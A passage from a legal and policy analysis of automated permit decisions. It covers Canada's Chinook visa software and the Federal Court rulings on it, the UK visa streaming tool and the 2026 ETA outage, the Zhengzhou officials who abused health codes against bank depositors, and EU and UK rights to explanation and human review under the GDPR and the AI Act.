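Outside scrutiny was limited. The National Research Council of Canada examined the method in 2018 and called it "excellent", but Nalbandian objects that the council is itself a government body. The review predates the Directive and, according to the catalogue entry for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), does not cover everything the Directive requires. IRCC told parliament that nobody had found the department or its staff in breach of the Directive.

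The electronic travel authorisation, one of Canada's most automated permits, has no published assessment. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, a program can check eligibility and admissibility and make the final decision to approve, using only rules that officers wrote. IRCC did not have to assess the program because it is older than the assessment requirement.

The duty to inform people about recourse does not itself provide any recourse. Someone refused a visitor visa in Canada cannot have the merits of the decision reviewed, but can complain to the Canadian Human Rights Commission or, with the Federal Court's permission, seek judicial review there.

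### Chinook and the missing spreadsheets

Much of the litigation has concerned Chinook, a simpler program than the triage system. Chinook displays information from IRCC's case-management system in a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet, so an officer can work through many applications at once. It also helps the officer draft refusal notes from standard wording. It contains no decision-making algorithm and recommends no outcome, according to IRCC's description in the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*.

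Chinook can still affect how well an officer considers a case. Suppose an officer reads one row of a spreadsheet and inserts a ready-made sentence about the applicant's weak ties to her home country. The sentence may be right, but it would look the same if the officer had never opened the applicant's documents. To judge how well the officer considered the case, a court would need to know what the officer saw and did.

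In *Ocran v. Canada* (2022), a study permit case, the department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets, so they were missing from the record it sent to the court. The government filed an affidavit to address their absence. The judge dismissed the case on other grounds and did not resolve the issue of the missing spreadsheets, according to the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association's survey *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*.

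The leading case is *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023 FC 464). An officer in Ankara had refused a work permit because he was not satisfied that the applicant would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The applicant argued that the refusal was based on artificial intelligence (AI), namely Chinook. Justice Brown found on the evidence that an officer had made the decision. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, although IRCC says Chinook contains no AI, but he considered its use irrelevant. The court had to examine whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, and he said a different approach would "elevate process over substance".

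Fasken's *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023), a law firm's bulletin, interpreted the judgment as approving AI assistance in official decisions. BC Injury Law's headline, *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions*, overstated the judgment, because the judge had found that the officer, not the software, made the decision.

Other applicants also lost on this point. In a case described in Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*, a woman complained that she and her relatives received almost identical decisions. The court found this unsurprising because the family had submitted the same supporting documents. It rejected her account of how Chinook worked as speculation and cited four rulings from 2023, including *Haghshenas*, for the view that using Chinook is not suspect in itself.

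In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024 FC 1554), the court considered how much applicants may learn about the use of Chinook. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the answer as "not much at all".

There is a good argument for the judges' approach. If an officer writes that an applicant has no assets when the file contains the deeds to her house, the court can set the refusal aside without knowing anything about the software. The applicant does not have to prove where the mistake came from. Treating every refusal prepared with Chinook as suspect would also send many well-founded decisions back for no benefit.

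The approach works less well when the reasons look adequate but the officer gave the case little thought. Judges expect only brief reasons from visa officers, and stock wording can easily meet that standard. The applicant then needs evidence of how the officer used the program, but the department controls that evidence and, in *Ocran*, had not kept it. It seems unfair to dismiss her account as speculation then. The court could require the department to keep the spreadsheets, or at least draw a conclusion against the department when they are missing.

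None of these rulings settles whether the triage tiers are lawful. An applicant would have difficulty challenging them because she cannot see the rules used to sort her file.

### The British streaming tool

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green, based partly on the applicant's nationality. Officials gave red applications more scrutiny. According to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, the tool had processed every visa application for years.

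The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaign group represented by the legal non-profit Foxglove, sought judicial review in 2020. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), JCWI's lawyers argued that the tool discriminated directly on grounds of race, which includes nationality under the Equality Act 2010, and that it was irrational because past refusals fed into later ratings. JCWI also argued that a rating encouraged officials to look for reasons to agree with it.

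As with ETIAS's risk indicators, feedback from past refusals could confirm itself and keep a nationality on the suspect list indefinitely. Suppose officials refuse 10% of green applications and 20% of otherwise identical red ones, because they examine red ones more critically. A nationality goes on the list if its refusal rate exceeds 15%. If one country reaches 16% in an unusual year, its citizens move to the red stream, where officials refuse 20% of their applications. The country then qualifies for the list every year, even though its citizens are no more likely to break the rules than those of a country that stayed at 10%.

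Government lawyers replied on 3 August 2020, before the case reached a hearing, that the Home Office would stop using the tool, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The suspension began four days later. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the Home Office planned to finish a redesign by 30 October, consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, and assess how the new process would affect equality and data protection.

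JCWI challenged the tool's design, so it did not have to show that the tool had changed the result of any particular application. The applicant in *Haghshenas* challenged a single refusal and had to connect the software to it. The firms in *Borealis* had a similar advantage to JCWI's when they challenged the EU's correction factor. An organisation can also afford a case that would cost a refused tourist far more than the trip itself.

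The withdrawal left the legal questions unanswered. The Equality Act lets ministers authorise some distinctions by nationality in immigration decisions, so JCWI might have lost its main argument. People the tool had rated red got no judgment they could use to challenge an old refusal. The Home Office also kept control of the redesign. JCWI's legal policy director, Chai Patel, said in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* (2020) that the whole immigration system had to be rebuilt to detect such bias.

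Four years later, Schwarzmann found that the Home Office still did not routinely disclose its use of automated tools and was not legally required to publish an assessment before using a tool. She is a lawyer for migrants, and the authorities had never told any of her clients that such a tool was involved in their case. Canada's assessments are incomplete, but lawyers can at least use them to find out which tools exist.

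### The UK travel authorisation and the outage of June 2026

The UK's electronic travel authorisation (ETA) is for visitors who do not need a visa. It costs £20, is normally valid for two years and allows visits of up to six months. Most applicants who use the official app receive an automatic decision within minutes, according to a Home Office factsheet cited by VisasNews (2026). The Home Office advises allowing three working days.

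The Home Office's *Electronic Travel Authorisation* explains that airlines, ferry companies and train operators check passengers' permission to travel by automatically querying government records. Since early 2026, citizens of 84 countries have needed an electronic travel authorisation, and carriers must turn away anyone without one.

A refused applicant has no right of appeal, although applicants refused under ETIAS will have one. The usual remedy is to apply for a visitor visa, which costs more and can take weeks but lets her submit evidence. She could also seek judicial review, but few people would pay a lawyer over a weekend trip to London.

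On 3 June 2026, some people applying for an ETA met error messages and queues of more than an hour, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Others had applied but were still waiting for an answer. Geraghty (2026), in *UK ETA system disruption causing boarding denials*, reported that carriers had turned passengers away from flights, trains and ferries. People who already had an ETA could still travel.

An Australian teacher told the travel magazine Afar that she had applied for travel authorisation on 2 June, the day before her flight from Barcelona to London. She was going to a concert she had waited 17 years to see. At the airport she showed confirmation that her application was being processed, but the airline refused to let her board. The authorisation arrived that evening. She lost the money she had spent on flights, accommodation and the concert ticket.

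Afar's *Flying to the U.K.?* (2026) notes that most travel insurance does not cover flights missed because of visa or authorisation problems. The Home Office replied that it had still met its three-working-day processing standard, but did not tell the magazine how many people the fault had affected or how long it had lasted. The teacher's application met that standard, since she received her answer in about a day. Applying so late was a risk, but travellers used to getting an ETA within minutes could easily do the same.

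Judicial review could not have helped her in time. The Home Office had not refused her, so there was no refusal to set aside, and a challenge to the delay would have taken far longer than the delay itself.

A better remedy would be an emergency rule allowing carriers to accept proof of a pending application during an outage and leave the remaining checks to border officers. Mayer Brown reports that the Home Office already gives carriers temporary discretion to accept certain expired British passports from dual citizens who also carry a valid foreign passport.

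The objection to this rule is that the ETA is supposed to identify dangerous people before they travel. But border officers could still refuse entry on arrival, and until recently these visitors came without advance authorisation. The rule would also require the Home Office to announce an outage promptly. The authorities had not yet announced one when VisasNews reported the queues in June.

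## China's health codes and the Zhengzhou red codes

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in Chinese cities needed a permit called a health code for everyday journeys, such as taking the metro or going to a supermarket. The code was a coloured square barcode on a phone. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used these codes to stop more than a thousand bank customers who wanted their savings back.

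### How a colour became a permit

The first health codes appeared in February 2020 in Shenzhen and Hangzhou, where the technology companies Tencent and Alibaba developed them with the city governments. They ran inside WeChat and Alipay, apps that most Chinese smartphone owners already had. According to *COVID-19 and Health Code*, the system spread to more than 300 cities and at least 900 million users.

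To register, a user entered her name, national identity number, address, state of health and travel over the past 14 days. The program combined her answers with data from hospitals, public transport and phone networks, and gave her a colour. Cong, in *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance*, describes the rules in early 2020:

| Colour | Consequence | How to return to green |
|---|---|---|
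| Green | Free movement | Not applicable, but the code expired without regular health reports |
| Yellow | One week of quarantine | Report normal health for 7 days in a row |
| Red | Two weeks of quarantine | Report normal health for 14 days in a row |

Thornton points out in *Grid Meets Web* that no law clearly required people to have a health code, but few could manage without one. Guards checked phones at the entrances to housing estates, offices and shops. They let in people with green codes, and were supposed to stop everyone else and report them to the disease control department. Some places also had a barcode at the door, which visitors scanned to record their visit and update their colour.

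Health code checks were not uniform. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu, 2021) draws on interviews with 38 users, one of whom said that speaking the Shanghai dialect was enough to get past the guard at her housing estate. Local officials kept a journalist living near Wuhan at home for two more weeks after his code had turned green.

### Local rules, only partly public

Each city or province could set its own rules. In one district of Shenzhen, the codes of people who missed their regular COVID test turned yellow a few days later. Suzhou had Alibaba's engineers change the program so that officials could mark the city's 8 million migrants as "provisionally safe" and easily withdraw that status. Early on, many cities did not recognise each other's codes, and one of Liu's interviewees had to register with four systems in a month.

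Some authorities published their criteria. In March 2022 Fujian province listed seven grounds for a red code and nine for a yellow one, according to the newspaper reporter Zhang. Red covered infected people and their close contacts, among others, while yellow covered people "potentially associated" with a case. A computer can apply the "potentially associated" category only if someone specifies how near two phones must have been and for how long. Fujian also admitted that it had assigned colours first and then gradually removed people who had not visited a risk area.

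The public did not know exactly how the programs assigned the colours, according to *Digital risk distribution and COVID-19*. Cong could not identify all the data sources either. A person with a yellow code might therefore know her category but not which record had put her in it.

### Wrong colours and how people changed them

Some failures were simple breakdowns. Hangzhou's system crashed during the morning rush hour on 20 February 2020, and a month later the systems in Hebei province and the city of Kunming failed for hours. Some guards wrote down people's details on paper, while others let nobody in.

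In March 2020, a student in Tianjin found that his health code had turned red for no apparent reason. The helpline could only pass on his appeal. The code turned green again at two in the morning, and nobody explained why.

*Red, Yellow, Green* (Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen, 2023) describes three complaints in Changsha in 2022. In July Tao took the two tests required of new arrivals, but her code turned yellow on the fifth day. The complaint form had spaces for three test results, so the helpline told her to take a third test. She did so that evening, and the next day a staff member changed the code by hand.

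In September a friend with a train to catch waited ten minutes on the helpline before the call was cut off, then another 30 minutes on a second call. The person who answered turned her code green, and she caught the train.

The third complaint took longer. Another friend, Jing, received a message that she had crossed paths with an infected person at a quarantine hotel she had never been near. After 50 minutes on hold, she learned that the system was under maintenance. The district disease control office sent her to a community centre, where a worker would forward complaints only from people with a ticket to leave the city that day. The worker said many departments could assign a yellow code, but her office could not cancel one. The worker forwarded Jing's complaint the next morning anyway, and the code turned green within seconds.

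These accounts cannot show how common mistakes were, but the authorities clearly expected many complaints. Fujian increased its helpline staff to 200. Beijing added a bot for health-code problems to its general hotline, which received 76.4 million requests on all subjects in 2022, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. City News Service's *What to do about a wrongly colored health code?* (2022) explains that people in Shanghai could use an app to see the reason for a red or yellow code, and could appeal in the app or by phone. They had to provide documents, such as a hospital discharge certificate.

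In one case in Anhui province, the system recorded which office had changed a person's health code, when and why. In Ningguo Data Resources Bureau's *投诉其安康码被宁国市转为黄码* (2022), officials told a complainant that their code had turned yellow at 21:07 on 29 April. The data office in the city of Xuancheng had made the change at the request of another city, Bengbu, because the person had arrived from an area with an outbreak. Staff had rejected four appeals because the tests had been taken earlier than the rules allowed.

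### Red codes for bank depositors

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan stopped customers from withdrawing money, and depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou to protest. In June many found that their health codes had turned red. Some said it happened when they scanned a barcode at Zhengzhou's main railway station (Chang and Luo, 2022, *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*).

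Some depositors' phones falsely gave quarantine after arrival from abroad as the reason for their red codes, according to *环球时报评储户“被红码”*, an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times. People who had travelled with these depositors but had no money in the banks kept their green codes. A city hotline blamed a database problem.

According to the newsletter ChinAI, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily tried to find out who was responsible for the red codes. The provincial health commission referred them to the provincial big data office, which said that the city assigned the codes. The reporters could not reach the city's data office.

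Zhengzhou's discipline inspectors, who investigate misconduct by officials, opened an inquiry on 17 June and announced the results five days later. The South China Morning Post reported that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, of whom 446 had come to Zhengzhou and 871 were elsewhere. Those elsewhere had scanned a Zhengzhou code from home, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*.

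The inquiry found that two officials, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, decided to assign the red codes without authorisation. They were the head and deputy head of the social governance department in the city's epidemic control centre, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Feng was also a senior official on the city's Communist Party commission for politics and law, and Zhang led the city's Youth League committee. They ordered three others to carry out the decision: a director responsible for "stability maintenance", an employee of the city's data bureau, and an executive of a big data company.

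Feng lost his party title and his position, and the authorities demoted Zhang. The other three received lesser or unspecified disciplinary penalties. Caixin Global (2022) reported that the red codes were meant to prevent people from withdrawing their money from the banks.

The announcement left some of the depositors' other allegations unresolved. One woman in Zhengzhou told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives registered at her address had also turned red. Another, in Qingdao, said that her local code turned red a week after her Zhengzhou code, although she had not left home. If they were right, the official count of depositors did not include everyone affected, and the red codes had spread to another city's system.

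According to a social media post reported by Sixth Tone, homebuyers in Zhengzhou also received red codes after petitioning officials about a stalled building project. The inquiry into the bank case did not confirm this, and its announcement did not explain how officials had obtained the banks' customer details.

*Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022) reported that some depositors' codes turned red again in July. The city hotline confirmed that it had received complaints. After the events of June, depositors had little reason to assume that the new red codes were mistakes, though they could have been.

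### Which safeguards could have worked

Officials had deliberately used the system for another purpose, so correcting a calculation would not have solved the problem. The usual appeal would also have been of little use, because a negative test shows that a depositor is not infected but does not rule out that she has just arrived from abroad.

Ordinary errors also made the abuse easier to hide. People were used to codes changing colour for no clear reason, so a database fault was a plausible explanation. A single depositor's complaint might never have disproved it. The pattern became obvious only when many depositors compared their experiences and journalists publicised them.

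A log like the one in Anhui would have helped investigators identify whoever changed the codes. To stop the abuse early, someone outside the epidemic control centre would also have had to check the log. For example, a program could have compared everyone marked as a foreign arrival with the border records and reported any mismatches. This check would not have caught an official who chose a reason that was harder to disprove, such as contact with an infected person.

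Separating the roles might have prevented the abuse. Feng helped run epidemic control while holding a senior post on a commission concerned with social stability, so he had a possible motive to stop the protest and the authority to order red codes. Requiring a second person to approve manual changes would have helped only if that person did not report to him, since the three people he and Zhang instructed carried out the order.

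Abolishing manual changes altogether would be a mistake. They got Tao's friend onto her train, and the lack of them caused problems in Australian aged care. An authority could require independent approval for turning a green code red, since that restricts someone's freedom. It could still let helpline staff quickly correct a false red to restore that freedom, with checks afterwards in case an infected person had lied.

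Formal limits on the purpose of the codes already existed. When the inquiry opened, officials promised to punish violations of Henan's rules on managing health codes, according to *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud* (Cao, 2022). After the scandal, China's central government repeated that the codes were only for pandemic control (Chen, 2024). Such a rule makes it easier to punish an official for misusing the codes, but it cannot stop one whose subordinates obey him and whose changes nobody else examines.

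The depositors also received reasons for their red codes, but the reasons were false. Receiving them did not protect the depositors at the station, but it did give them evidence, because a person who has not left China knows that a notice calling her a foreign arrival is wrong. A vaguer notice, such as "at risk", would have been harder to dispute.

### Punishment without a clear remedy

The officials had to answer for their actions, and the inquiry was fast, but it was an internal disciplinary process. Chen Zhi, a lawyer quoted by Sixth Tone, said legal liability would depend on further investigation by the police or supervisory authorities.

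Yu and Zeuthen (2023), in *Local Politics in the Age of Automated Decision-Making in China*, call the punishment "performative disciplining" of local culprits. The penalties were real, and Feng was a senior figure in the city, but the announcement left the source of the customer data unexplained. Red codes returned in July, which suggests that punishing five people had not restored control over the system.

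The depositors' main remedy seems to have been getting their green codes back. The woman with four affected relatives said the whole family's codes turned green on the day the story was widely reported. Getting them back did not make up for a missed protest or a wasted journey, and the banks still held the savings. Thornton reports that one Zhengzhou resident, whose code had been wrong for three days, filed an administrative petition against the provincial health authority.

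Scholars apply Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law to such cases, which requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. Peking University professor Wang (2026) argues in *China*, a legal survey, that Article 24 also binds public authorities. Article 33 applies the law to state bodies except where its special provisions for them differ, and none of those provisions concerns automated decisions. On this reading, people also have a right to an explanation and can refuse decisions made without human participation.

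The second right would have helped little in Zhengzhou, because officials had ordered the red codes themselves. A similar gap can arise under European rules that cover only fully automated decisions. The duties of transparency and fairness fit the case better because the depositors received false reasons and officials had singled them out for their bank accounts. In comments that ChinAI translated, Wang also made a simpler argument, which does not depend on automation, that officials had used the codes for an illegitimate purpose and added irrelevant factors.

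Neither argument has had much effect in court. Wang writes that no citizen has yet sued the Chinese government over an automated administrative decision, and that the scandal made the law look more or less powerless against the state.

### After the codes

In November 2022 thousands of people demonstrated for an end to strict pandemic controls, in what Chen calls China's largest protests since 1989. The government then abandoned its zero-COVID policy and stopped using the health codes.

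It is harder to establish what happened to the data because they were spread across many local systems. In June 2022 the law professor Lao Dongyan recommended deleting health-code data a month after collection. But Thornton cites a 2020 New York Times analysis which found that Hangzhou's app sent users' locations and an identifying number to a server controlled by the police. Deleting the records in the app would not remove any copies the police kept.

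## The right to an explanation and a human reviewer, and whether reviewers correct errors

The Chinese privacy rule that scholars apply to health codes resembles an older European one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic visa refusal would be such a decision.

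There are three exceptions. A computer may make the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. A government that issues permits will normally need the third exception, because it has no contract with the applicant, and consent means little when the applicant cannot travel without the permit.

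When a decision rests on a contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees at least the right to have a person intervene, to state one's case and to contest the result. It leaves the safeguards for decisions authorised by law to the law in question. Such a law could have given permit applicants less protection than mobile phone customers, but the EU's highest court filled this gap.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

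In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the scores produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it made no decisions itself, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

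The CJEU held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision. According to the German court that had referred the question, banks relied on the score so strongly that a poor one led to a refusal "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which had the information OQ wanted, would have had no duty to provide it, and that duty might have fallen on a bank that did not have the information.

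Such a score is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if nobody objects to it. The judges also held that a law authorising automated decisions must guarantee human intervention and a chance to contest the result. The law must also require suitable statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. This gives permit applicants the minimum protection that Article 22 lists only for decisions based on a contract or consent.

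OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the ruling on whether a score counts as a decision came in December 2023. Few travellers could wait five years for such a ruling.

### A permit score that officials almost always follow

Suppose a ministry's software gives each visa applicant a risk score, and an official makes the final decision. Officials refuse 970 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores. The ministry says Article 22 does not apply because a person signed every refusal.

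Under SCHUFA, that argument would probably fail, because the score significantly affects applicants and officials almost always follow it. The ministry could reply that SCHUFA concerned separate companies, whereas here one authority both produces the score and makes the decision, so applicants can request all the information from it. But the CJEU also wanted to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by treating the score as only preparation, and a ministry could do this as easily as a bank.

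The ministry has a better defence if its officials examine each file properly and agree with the software. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the SCHUFA ruling depended on a factual finding about what lenders did with the score. A refusal rate of 97% does not show how much the score influenced the officials. The ministry could measure that influence by hiding the score from some of them. If those officials refused about 970 of 1,000 comparable applicants, the score would add few refusals. If they refused only 700, it would account for about 270.

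Canada already hides its software's approvals from some officers to check for mistakes. But applicants cannot run such a test themselves, and the court set no percentage above which a score counts as a decision. Given the 970 refusals, the ministry should at least have to show that its officials reach their own conclusions.

If a poor score only leads an official to examine an application more closely, and most applicants with poor scores still get a visa, the score does not determine the outcome. The test would therefore exclude many sorting tools, and probably most ETIAS risk indicators, since an official must handle every hit.

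### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not explain the refusal.

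An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed CK a better explanation. The company provided no further information, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. A court-appointed expert thought that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. In the expert's view, the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

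In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed a right to an explanation. A person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how they led to the result. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

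For example, a ministry might tell a refused visa applicant that her score was 48, that she needed 50, and that one more completed visit to the EU would have raised it to 53. If the ministry had overlooked a visit, she could send the stamp in her passport as proof. If it had not, she would know why she was refused, but not why one visit was worth five points. She could still challenge the rule as unreasonable, but she would need evidence about other applicants.

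EU producers such as steelworks can check their free carbon allowances because the formula is public and they have staff who can apply it. The judgment treats formulas differently. An individual given only a formula for a model with hundreds of variables could in effect be refused an explanation. An authority could publish the full rule for experts and send each applicant a short explanation, although the judgment does not require this.

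Companies and authorities often say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU held that they must then give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. Governments can still restrict access by law for purposes such as public security, so a border agency may be able to withhold more than a credit agency.

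### Why companies cannot use these rights

The GDPR protects natural persons (human beings), not companies. If a computer program refused transit permits to a self-employed lorry driver and a haulage company with 50 lorries for the same reason, only the driver could rely on Article 22. Nearly all holders of free carbon allowances are companies, so they could not rely on it either.

The regulation gives a company one remedy, which is to sue a data protection authority over a binding decision that concerns it. Dun & Bradstreet did so when the Austrian authority ordered it to explain CK's score. The regulation therefore lets a company go to court to keep an algorithm secret, but it does not help a company that is denied a permit by someone else's algorithm.

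A steelworks that is refused allowances must rely on administrative law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions and guarantees an effective remedy before a court to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. The claimants in *Borealis* went to court and got a ruling on the correction factor, but the Dutch firms never obtained all the figures used to calculate the factor.

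The judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria could help such firms indirectly. The judges drew on earlier case law that lets a national court examine other people's data in confidence and pass on what a party needs for an effective remedy. A steelworks could ask a court to treat its competitors' production figures the same way. The problem is much the same, but a judge might refuse because the case law concerns personal data.

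Sales notes that judicial review in the UK normally involves no order to disclose documents, no oral evidence and little expert evidence. Public bodies also have no general duty to give reasons, although fairness or a statute may require them. Courts rely instead on the authority's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. Sales expects challenges to automated decisions to need more expert evidence, perhaps with cross-examination, and sometimes a confidentiality ring, in which only named people may see the code. He says this would be slow and expensive. A small haulier might not be able to afford it, though a steel company probably could.

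### What the AI Act adds for travellers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. It can help people when an official made the decision and Article 22 of the GDPR therefore does not apply. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes legislators made in July 2026.

The list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess the security, migration or health risk of someone who intends to enter a member state, and systems that help officials examine visa, asylum and residence applications. It also includes systems that identify people at borders, except those that check travel documents. A European version of the British streaming tool would almost certainly be on the list, as would a machine-learning system that screened ETIAS applicants.

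A program that applies only rules written by people would probably fall outside the Act, which defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs. Frontex could therefore avoid the high-risk rules by using fixed indicators. A judge can read a fixed indicator, so this would not necessarily be a loophole, but it can discriminate just as badly as a learned one.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A separate provision requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A tool like Australia's aged-care one, whose results assessors could not override, would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

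Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the authority for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if an official made the decision, so it covers applicants whom Article 22 does not. EU or national law can restrict it. The applicant in *Haghshenas*, whose arguments about Canadian visa software failed, might have benefited from a similar right if the software had counted as high-risk AI.

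It is also unclear whether Article 86 protects applicants abroad. The Act lists "affected persons that are located in the Union" among those to whom it applies, and a Canadian applying from Toronto is not one of them. She could argue that Article 86 places the duty on the authority using the system, which is in the EU. This reading makes more sense, because otherwise the rules on visa screening would give most of the people screened no right to an explanation.

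Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, examine ETIAS and the EU's Visa Information System, which will soon profile applicants for short-stay visas as well. They argue that the remedies appear complete but are insufficient in practice. So many agencies and states contribute data that the reasons for a decision can be hard to trace, and most applicants are outside the EU, far from specialised legal help.

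The AI Act gives public bodies more access to information about AI systems than it gives travellers. Under the text in Osborne Clarke, a national body that protects fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and can request technical tests if the documents are not enough. An equality body could use these powers to test a suspicious indicator that no individual applicant could examine. If an immigration authority developed the system, the technical file must stay on the authority's premises, and only security-cleared inspectors may see it.

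Public authorities face lighter penalties than companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine an EU agency such as Frontex up to €750,000 for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, while a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own authorities can be fined.

### When the rules start

The rules for the listed high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. They now apply from 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Systems already in use have longer to comply, and AI components of the EU's large databases follow a separate timetable. The table shows how the dates seem to apply to public authorities.

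| System | First used | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| National visa-sorting tool | Before 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| National visa-sorting tool | From 2 December 2027 | First use |
| AI component of a large EU database | Before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| AI component of a large EU database | 2 August to 1 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
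| AI component of a large EU database | From 2 December 2027 | First use |

A component that enters service in July 2027 has almost five months longer to comply than one that enters service in September. ETIAS has no launch date, so with further delay any AI component it contains could miss the longest grace period. An AI tool added to ETIAS in 2028 would have to comply immediately, even if the rest of the system were older.

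Article 86 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify them do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who asked for an explanation before then would probably not get one. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

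### Carbon allowances and the high-risk list

The EU's formula for free allowances is not AI under the Act, because people wrote it and the software only calculates the result. It is harder to say what would happen if a learned system replaced the formula, as in the simulated carbon market.

The closest heading is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components used to run road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A program that allocates emission allowances to power stations isn't a safety component. The 2026 amendments define a safety function as preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property, and the European Union states in the preamble that tools used only for efficiency, automation or performance do not qualify. A system is also a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, but a mistaken allocation would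 only cost the operator money and would not make the power station dangerous. A road toll set by machine learning would probably fall outside the heading for the same reason.

Another heading covers essential public benefits and services, but only for natural persons, so it would not apply to a steelworks. If Lahti introduced compulsory carbon budgets and used AI to decide who received extra allowances for medical journeys, a patient might argue that the extra allowance was essential public assistance. That argument would be hard to make, because a larger budget lets the patient emit more but does not provide care or money. The other headings, such as education, employment and law enforcement, fit even less well.

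A learned system could therefore divide allowances worth billions of euros without counting as high-risk. This follows from the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, which a factory's allocation rarely threatens directly. Companies also have more money for lawyers than visa applicants do. But a plant can close because of its allocation, and its workers and suppliers would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

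The European Union's legislators were aware that the list leaves out many permits. In the preamble to the amendments, they cite tools that score applications for "various types of public permits or licences" as an example of where bias can arise outside high-risk systems. They did not add these tools to the list, but they allowed the tools' developers and users to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

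That could make it easier to test whether an AI system used nationality or home city as a substitute for ethnic origin, a problem that also arises with ETIAS. But an authority would still have to obtain the data, and applicants may be reluctant to state their ethnicity so that the government can check itself for discrimination. The Commission must review the high-risk list every year, so legislators could still add permits.

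### The UK's rules since 2025

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with provisions that took effect in February 2026. EU law prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas UK law now permits most of them if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

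The safeguards are similar to the EU's: the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the Home Office let software refuse visas, it would not need the specific legal authorisation that EU law requires, but a refused applicant could ask for a person to look at the case. Her right to see the data would be weaker, because the Home Office can withhold personal data if disclosure would harm immigration control.

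UK law treats a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in making it. The court in SCHUFA faced a similar question, and a British judge could consider that ruling but would not have to follow it. In the example of the 970 refusals, the judge would have to ask what the officials did with each file as well as how often they agreed with the score.

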